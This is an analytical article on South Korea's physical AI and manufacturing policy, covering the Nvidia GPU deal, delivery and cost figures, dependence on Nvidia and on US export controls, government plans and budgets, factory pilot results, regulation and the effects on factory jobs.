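In June 2026, Bae met Huang in Seoul and asked that the 260,000 GPUs arrive without delay, according to Herald Business. He also wanted an AI factory (data centre) using Vera Rubin, the generation of chips after Blackwell, built before the end of the year. On 8 June the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group to buy and run 9,704 GPUs for the government, at a cost of more than 2 trillion won, as 김 (2026) reported in *정부, 엔비디아 GPU 9704장 확보…이달 구매 발주 진행*.

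The promises grew again on 24 July, when Lee hosted an AI summit in San Francisco. Nguyen (2026) reported in *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* that Korean and foreign companies agreed to pursue a $950 billion semiconductor partnership and cooperation on data centres and physical AI. NVIDIA announced that its partnership with SK would be worth more than $500 billion and that Naver's data centre in Sejong would expand to 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 GPUs.

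SK plans to serve "surging demand for global compute", which could turn out to be the kind of data-centre business Ha had warned against three days earlier.

Hyundai's plans focused more on factories. The group presented a standard robot design it had developed with Nvidia for others to build on. According to the Electronic Times, Hyundai's chairman, Chung Euisun, also described a 9 trillion won site at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the west coast, with a robot manufacturing cluster and an AI data centre.

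GPU deliveries have been slower than the announcements. On 9 November 2026, vice science minister Ryu Je-myung told parliament that 10,000 GPUs bought with a 2025 supplementary budget were in the country and in use (이, 2026, *정부, 젠슨황 논란에 "한국 GPU 확보 차질 없을 것*). More were arriving under contracts for 2026. Four days later, Bae said the government had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 GPUs it was buying directly and expected the rest by early 2027 (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속*). Another 15,000 would come through the National AI Computing Center.

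The 21,000 are 8 percent of the 260,000, but the two numbers are in different units. Bae counted in "B200 equivalents", which measure computing power against one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a more powerful chip counts as more than one. 이데일리's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) put the government's purchases for 2026 at about 19,000 B200 equivalents. If these are the 9,704 chips that the ministry ordered in June, each counts as about two. The government could then reach its 50,000 with far fewer chips. Korea would still get the computing power, but these units can't be added to the earlier count of 65,000 chips.

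The costs also look higher than in 2025. The June order works out at more than 200 million won per chip, probably including servers and installation. For 2027, the ministry planned to spend about 4 trillion won on 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, or 400 million won each, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*. At the June price, 260,000 GPUs would cost 52 trillion won, more than $35 billion, compared with the original estimate of up to $10 billion. Newer chips are more powerful, so this isn't simply a price rise, but the companies may have to pay much more than the first reports suggested.

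Bae's count covered only the government's share. The private companies are to receive about 210,000 GPUs, four-fifths of the total, and many of these are not due yet. SK plans to finish the first phase of its data centre by late 2027. Naver plans to start with 55 megawatts in 2027 and reach 200 in 2028, according to Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026).

GPUs can also go unused after delivery. In September 2026 only 51.8 percent of the government's first 10,104 GPUs, or about 5,200 chips, were in use, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cited the Korean news agency Newsis. The government had allocated them to 215 projects. This complicates another of Ha's arguments for the deal. He told JTBC that, apart from pay, AI researchers leave Korea because it has no GPUs, and that the deal had untangled "one knot in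 a tangled skein". If nearly half the chips are idle, buying more won't by itself keep researchers in Korea, though they may well have needed more chips in 2025, and a project can take months to start using its allocation.

### When Huang resigned

After Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over a scandal about his personal conduct, the Korean government had to find out how much the deal depended on him. Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". An industry official told Nam that verbal commitments might need review (*Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, 2026).

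The science ministry met Nvidia's Korean office the next day. A ministry official said Nvidia had confirmed that it made the pledge as a company and would keep it, as 안 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의⋯"GPU 공급 차질 無*. The Council held an emergency meeting on supplies, and Ha promised to work with ministries and companies on the consequences. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and Ha responded on Facebook with the words "truly dynamic AI world", as 안 (2026) reported in *하정우, 젠슨황 CEO 복귀에 "참으로 다이나믹한 AI월드*.

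The government's orders were safer than Musk's remark implied. Ryu had explained that a state agency buys the GPUs through server suppliers such as Hewlett Packard, not directly from Nvidia, under contracts with delivery dates. The security of each private company's share depends on what that company has signed.

### Dependence on Nvidia and Washington

Even if every chip arrives, Korea will have built much of its physical AI on one American company's products. Nvidia had 92 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2025, according to figures Jo cited. In June 2026 Segye Ilbo reported the view that Huang chose Korean partners because he wanted to control the world market for physical AI before a competitor appeared.

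Software may tie Korean manufacturers to Nvidia more tightly than chips do. Hyundai builds its virtual plants in Omniverse, Nvidia's simulation platform, and develops robots with Isaac, another Nvidia product. If Nvidia raised its prices, Hyundai could buy other chips for its next data centre, but it might also have to rebuild the virtual plants and retrain the robots. Nvidia also bought 4.13 percent of Naver, Ha's former employer, for 1.34 trillion won on 6 November 2026.

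Korea has some leverage in return, because Nvidia has good reason not to mistreat SK Hynix and Samsung, which make high-bandwidth memory for its GPUs. Each Blackwell GPU can need up to eight stacks of this memory, so the 260,000 GPUs alone could require about two million stacks.

That gives less protection against the US government, which can restrict exports regardless of what Nvidia wants. On 2 November 2025, two days after the deal, President Donald Trump said that no one outside the United States would have the most advanced chips. The Asia Business Daily noted that the remark seemed to be aimed at China but raised questions about supplies to allies. The United States has not cut off Korea's supply since then, and Vera Rubin hardware had reached the country by late November 2026. But in June 2026 the United States restricted exports of an AI model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

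Ha responded to that episode on 31 August 2026, at his first press conference as vice chair. According to The Korea Times, he said such controls could return at any time and that unequal access to leading models could open gaps in national capabilities. He said Korea therefore had to keep its own ability to make frontier models, meaning models that match the world's best. He was less sure how to do this, and called for a review of whether the national foundation model project was still viable.

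This protects Korea well against a ban on foreign models, but only partly against a ban on chips, because Korea trains its own models on American GPUs. Ha's proposal that data centres use Korean AI chips would help with a chip ban, although Korean designers have so far concentrated on chips that run finished models. If Washington withheld GPUs, those chips might keep Korea's existing models working, but its developers would struggle to train new ones.

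## From argument to government plans, budgets and first results

The Korean government was funding AI in factories before Ha joined it. In October 2024, under President Yoon Suk Yeol, it launched an "AI autonomous manufacturing" programme with 26 lead projects, which it expected to draw 3.7 trillion won of public and private investment. It aimed to raise productivity by 30 percent, halve defects and cut energy use by 10 percent, and expected 200 projects by 2027.

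The government was also planning for robots before Ha took office in June 2025. SPRi, a Korean software policy institute, lists a January 2024 robot plan worth more than 3 trillion won, a March 2025 revision of the national list of strategic technologies to reflect physical AI, and an April 2025 alliance for humanoid (human-shaped) robots. The ministries seem to have turned to manufacturing before Ha did, since his own book still had no heading on it when he took office.

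### From lead projects to an action plan

In August 2025, two months after Ha's appointment as AI secretary, the government announced 15 lead projects for AI. According to SPRi, seven of them are for business and centre on physical AI in manufacturing. One aims to put Korea among the top three countries in humanoids by 2030. Ha was in a position to shape the list, but it also continued work the ministries had started.

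Ha had even less influence on the M.AX Alliance, which the industry ministry launched in September 2025. It had about 1,500 member companies and institutions by May 2026. The ministry planned more than 200 AI-equipped plants by the end of that year and 500 by 2030, and expected them to raise productivity by over 30 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Without AI Transformation, Manufacturing Survival Is at Risk*. The figures of 200 and 30 percent match those in the 2024 programme.

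The number of plants is a poor measure of progress. In May, industry minister Kim Jung-kwan showcased a Daejeon bakery that uses AI in making its fried buns, and praised sensors that monitor fermenting rice wine. These may well be good investments, but if a bakery and a shipyard each count as one plant, the ministry could reach 500 without solving the problem of the uneven gap.

Ha's influence is easiest to see in the national AI action plan, which he described in December 2025 and the Council published in February 2026. Designing the national strategy was the AI secretary's job. The plan aims to make Korea first in the world in both physical AI and manufacturing by 2030 and calls for a separate "Manufacturing AI 2030" strategy, according to the text on Smart City Korea (2026). There is no agreed way to rank countries in physical AI. Lee's *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑* (2026), a briefing on the government's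 later targets, lists two that are easier to check, which are to raise Korea's share in humanoids from 1 to 20 percent and its rank in manufacturing productivity from sixth to first.

The Council and the ministries published Manufacturing AI 2030 on 29 June 2026. It calls for 20 trillion won of public and private investment by 2030, as Hong (2026) reported in *S. Korea to build national AI library from master craftsmen's know-how*. A national data library would store production records and tacit knowledge, such as how an experienced worker can tell that a machine is about to fail. This policy follows Ha's premise about factory data more closely than any other. Kim said that ministries and private experts had spent six months on the strategy, so Ha was in office for roughly the first four of those months.

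The science ministry's physical AI plan of March 2026 aimed to make Korea an exporter of the technology, according to 박 (2026), in *정부, 3대 기반기술 개발·메가 프로젝트로 'K-피지컬 AI' 확보*. Ha was still AI secretary then and may have contributed to the plan, but he didn't publicly call for Korea to become an "intelligence exporter" until July.

### What the 1,558 trillion won is for

President Lee announced the three mega-projects on 29 June 2026, two months after Ha left. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), an official account, puts their cost at 1,558 trillion won. Very little of that is for physical AI. Samil PwC's *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026) breaks down 1,461 trillion won of it into 800 trillion for memory-chip plants, 81 trillion for chip packaging, 30 trillion for chip research and 550 trillion for data centres. It has no entry for physical AI. Even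 if all the remaining 97 trillion went to physical AI, that would be 6 percent of the total.

Most of the money is also to come from private companies such as Samsung and SK, while the state arranges electricity, water, land and permits. Edaily's *반도체·AI에 1350조 쏟는다…정부, 첨단산업 메가프로젝트 시동* (2026) describes the 550 trillion won for data centres as private investment that the government wants to attract, although Theresia writes that companies "collectively invested" it. The first of these centres will not open until 2029.

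The government gave targets for physical AI but no total figure. It wants humanoids for ten industries on the market by 2028 and at least 1,000 AI robots installed in factories each year. It also plans "data factories" to collect training data, a Korean foundation model for robots, and a robot manufacturing site at Saemangeum, where the announcement gave momentum to Hyundai's own project (황, 2026, *'대한민국 대도약 3대 메가 프로젝트', 현대차 새만금 프로젝트 힘!*).

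It is hard to say how much of this comes from Ha. Samil PwC treats the mega-projects as an extension of existing policy, including the national AI strategy Ha had worked on. Caixin Global's *South Korea bets on chips and AI in sweeping industrial push* (2026) reports that Lee described a cycle in which factory data feeds the data centres, which then improve manufacturing and robots. That sounds much like Ha's token factory, but Lee described it first. Ha may have influenced the president while serving as secretary, or he may have based his later speeches on the president's plan.

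His role since August is clearer. In his inaugural address, Ha said the Council would check whether the mega-projects were leading to real projects, investment and growth, as 안 (2026) reported in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집*. He also has to manage a rivalry between the industry and science ministries. At the June briefing, Kim called it a pity that physical AI had not gone to his ministry, and 박 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 1강, 부처 단합부터*, reported fears that the two ministries would compete for control. Ha can mediate between them, but he can't move money from one to the other. When he promised results that people could feel, his examples were the handling of complaints and taxes, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*.

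### Making a factory work as one machine

Much of the physical AI plan still consists of targets, but one research programme already has teams, a budget and trial results. The science ministry is running it from 2026 to 2030 at a cost of 1.4131 trillion won. Drawing on the Seoul Economic Daily, 李 reports in *韩国砸10亿美元押注“物理AI”！* that 736.8 billion won is for North Jeolla Province and 676.3 billion for South Gyeongsang.

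In the North Jeolla half, researchers are trying to get machines of different brands to work together. A car-parts plant might have a milling machine from one maker, a robot arm from another and self-driving carts from a third, each with its own control software, so if the milling machine finishes early, the cart still arrives at its usual time. The researchers are building a common software layer that connects the machines to each other and to the plant's existing production and business systems. AI then plans the layout and the carts' routes, tests them in a digital twin and sends the result to the real equipment.

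The researchers are also developing two foundation models. One will monitor safety, efficiency and quality across the whole plant, and the other will coordinate the robots within a single process. Chang Young-jae of the university KAIST, who leads the North Jeolla project, describes a factory as one giant robot made up of many smaller ones. The eventual goal is a "dark factory", which needs no lights because it runs without people.

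The South Gyeongsang half is closer to the welding problem. Its researchers are developing a "large action model" to control equipment. The model learns from recorded movements of workers and robots, combined with spatial data and the laws of physics. Cha Suk-won, the Seoul National University professor in charge, said 13 companies had agreed to share tacit knowledge from their plants. His team will build a model of each process and then apply it at other manufacturers with similar processes.

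That tests Ha's premise about data, and 13 companies is a respectable start. But manufacturers with similar processes often compete, so the programme will probably need to offer contributors something in return, such as payment or earlier access to the model.

### A layout in three hours

In a 2025 trial, AI designed a robot factory in about three hours. According to the project team, three or four experts would normally need almost a month. This would save a company several months of skilled labour and let it compare dozens of layouts instead of one or two. However, the time saved does not show how well a plant built to the design would run, and a manufacturer seldom needs a new layout.

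The method also suits new factories better than old ones. 이, who visited the project's laboratory at Jeonbuk National University in August 2026, reported that some older machines have no interface through which outside software could control them, and that changing a process that already works is expensive. Lee Jun-woo, who manages the programme at a state agency, said it was easier to include physical AI when designing a new plant. This is awkward for Ha's argument, since the industrial base he is counting on consists of existing factories. Lee also said the project could not yet package and sell whole factories, although Ha was discussing how to export them less than three months later.

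The university also has results from real production lines. In 2025 it ran a pilot with KAIST, Hyundai and others, using 21.9 billion won of government money (Jung, 2026, *Jeonbuk National University positions physical AI at core of global leadership bid*). Three car-parts makers took part.

| Company | What the project automated | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| DH Autolead | Moving steering wheels between machining steps, and assembly | Output up 7.4% |
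| Daeseung Precision | Moving materials and machining hydraulic control blocks | Output up 11.4%, defect rate down 19.4% |
| Donghae Metal | Moving and loading body parts for welding | Output up 5.1%, lead time down 10% |

These gains are believable and useful, but well below the government's targets of more than 30 percent for AI-equipped plants and, according to Herald Business, 20 percent for key industries. Most of the improvement probably came from moving and loading parts. At Donghae Metal, the robots brought parts to the welding process, which is much easier than adjusting a torch to an uneven gap.

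Three pilots can't show what physical AI would do for national productivity. Output rose, but productivity also depends on what the robots cost and how many hours people worked. Without a similar production line that the project didn't change, it is hard to tell how much output would have risen anyway, for instance from increased orders. Companies that join a pilot are also likely to be keener and better prepared than average.

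Even if the pilot results are solid, many more plants would have to match them to raise national output much. If plants that make 5 percent of Korea's manufactured goods each raised their output by 8 percent, the average of the three pilots, total manufacturing output would grow by only 0.4 percent.

### The 2027 budget and small manufacturers

The government's draft budget for 2027 raises spending on physical AI from 900 billion to 3.1 trillion won (김, 2026, *정부, 내년 피지컬 AI 확 키운다…9천억→3조 1000억*). The National Assembly had not approved it as of late November. Ten years of spending at the 2027 level would total 31 trillion won, about 2 percent of the mega-projects' headline figure.

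Small manufacturers would get 172.8 billion won for trials, less than 6 percent of the physical AI budget. The ministry for small businesses wants to pay for several kinds, which 김 described in November:

- For manual work that ordinary automation can't handle, such as jobs where parts vary in size and shape, 79 groups of companies would get up to 1 billion won each over two years.
- For dangerous work such as casting and welding, 39 groups would get up to 2 billion won each over two years.
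- For trials across a whole factory, ten groups would get up to 4.5 billion won each over three years.
- For AI companies that need a real factory in which to test a product, the state would cover the full cost of about 205 trials a year, at 200 to 400 million won each.

The science ministry would spend another 40 billion won on a centre where robots practise industrial tasks. When a robot fails, a person corrects its movements by remote control, and the correction becomes training data. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has said that at the current pace physical AI could take 100,000 years to reach the level of today's LLMs. One centre of about 1,000 square metres can therefore close only a small part of that gap.

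Small and medium-sized companies make up 99.6 percent of Korean manufacturers, and uptake among them is weak. About 70 percent of the companies that adopted "smart factory" systems under an earlier programme are still at the basic level, according to Song Chi-pyung, an official at the agency that runs the trials. Such companies lack specialists, data and experience, according to 성, who reported that the government has responded with a joint programme to bring the science ministry's research into small firms' factories.

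Cost is also an obstacle. Under the October version of the plan, the state would pay at most 70 percent of the cost of a trial on manual or dangerous work. A company that received the full 1 billion won would have to find about 430 million won of its own for a technology that might not work. Fully funded trials avoid this risk, but they are mainly meant to help AI suppliers prove their products. Song said the ministry wanted to create good examples before promoting the technology more widely. That approach is sensible, but it means most small manufacturers will wait several years.

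### Rules written for machines that follow instructions

Even a company with the money and a working robot may not be able to use the robot freely. Experts told The Asia Business Daily in August 2026 that Korea's workplace safety and product liability laws assume that people operate machines. If a welding robot chooses its own path and injures someone, its manufacturer, the AI developer or the shipyard could be blamed. Privacy law also makes collecting data more expensive, because companies have to make people unidentifiable in any video they use for training.

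The experts disagreed about the remedy. Yoo Seunghoon of Seoul National University of Science and Technology wants new safety certification that allows whatever the law doesn't specifically forbid, and insurance for accidents that AI decisions cause. Lee Byungheon of Kwangwoon University thinks it is too early to settle the rules and would start with limited exemptions, known as regulatory sandboxes. The government has mostly followed Lee's approach. It promises "unprecedented regulatory sandboxes", and its action plan calls for changing the law so that developers can safely train AI on original personal data. Sandboxes are quicker, but a shipyard is unlikely to buy hundreds of robots under an exemption that may expire.

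### Imported parts

Korea uses many robots but is weaker at designing them and making their key parts. Korean suppliers provide 45 percent of the key components for humanoids, and the government wants to raise that share to 80 percent, according to Financial News' *The government will invest 5 trillion won in humanoids and Physical AI* (2026). The article's English text gives 230 billion won for humanoids and 280 billion for trials of physical AI. Together these are about a tenth of the total in the headline, so the real amounts are probably 2.3 and 2.8 trillion. The government also plans to buy 1,080 Korean humanoids by 2030 and give them to universities and research institutes, so the purchases will help robot makers more than factories.

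Researchers at the Jeonbuk laboratory collect data with a robot from the Chinese company Unitree and train their models in Nvidia's simulator. But the project's head, Kim Soon-tae, says it should develop Korean technology and not simply import foreign software.

Money Today's *Even if China has robots, it's not everything* (2026) reports that officials respond that a robot's "brain" matters more than its body. The government is spending 340 billion won over two years on a Korean world model to replace foreign tools, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kick-off Briefing for Physical AI Leading Technology Development Project*. This may be the right priority, because good control software could run on many kinds of robot. But Korean software on a Chinese robot would be harder to sell to the buyers Ha has in mind, who are wary of China.

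### Factory jobs

Kim Jung-kwan rejects the idea that AI will replace people. He told reporters in May 2026 that the average welder was around 60 and that the next generation was not learning welders' skills. He expects workers to become "robot managers" and thinks the government should provide retraining.

This is a good answer for shipyards, where a robot would often take a job that nobody wants, but it is less convincing for car plants, where many people want to keep their jobs. Hyundai Motor's union said in January 2026 that no humanoid robot could enter the company's plants without an agreement between labour and management. The Jeonbuk pilots also automated carrying and loading, which people do now.

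Ha has said little in public about factory jobs. In September 2026 he acknowledged that data centres employ few people and said they should have to hire locally, according to 최. He also said in his inaugural address that the gains from AI must not go only to a few companies or groups. Neither remark addresses what happens to factory workers such as welders and assemblers.

His plan gives him a practical reason to say more. The 13 companies in South Gyeongsang can agree to share their data, but their workers have the tacit knowledge. A welder who expects the recordings to train a replacement has little incentive to demonstrate the best technique.
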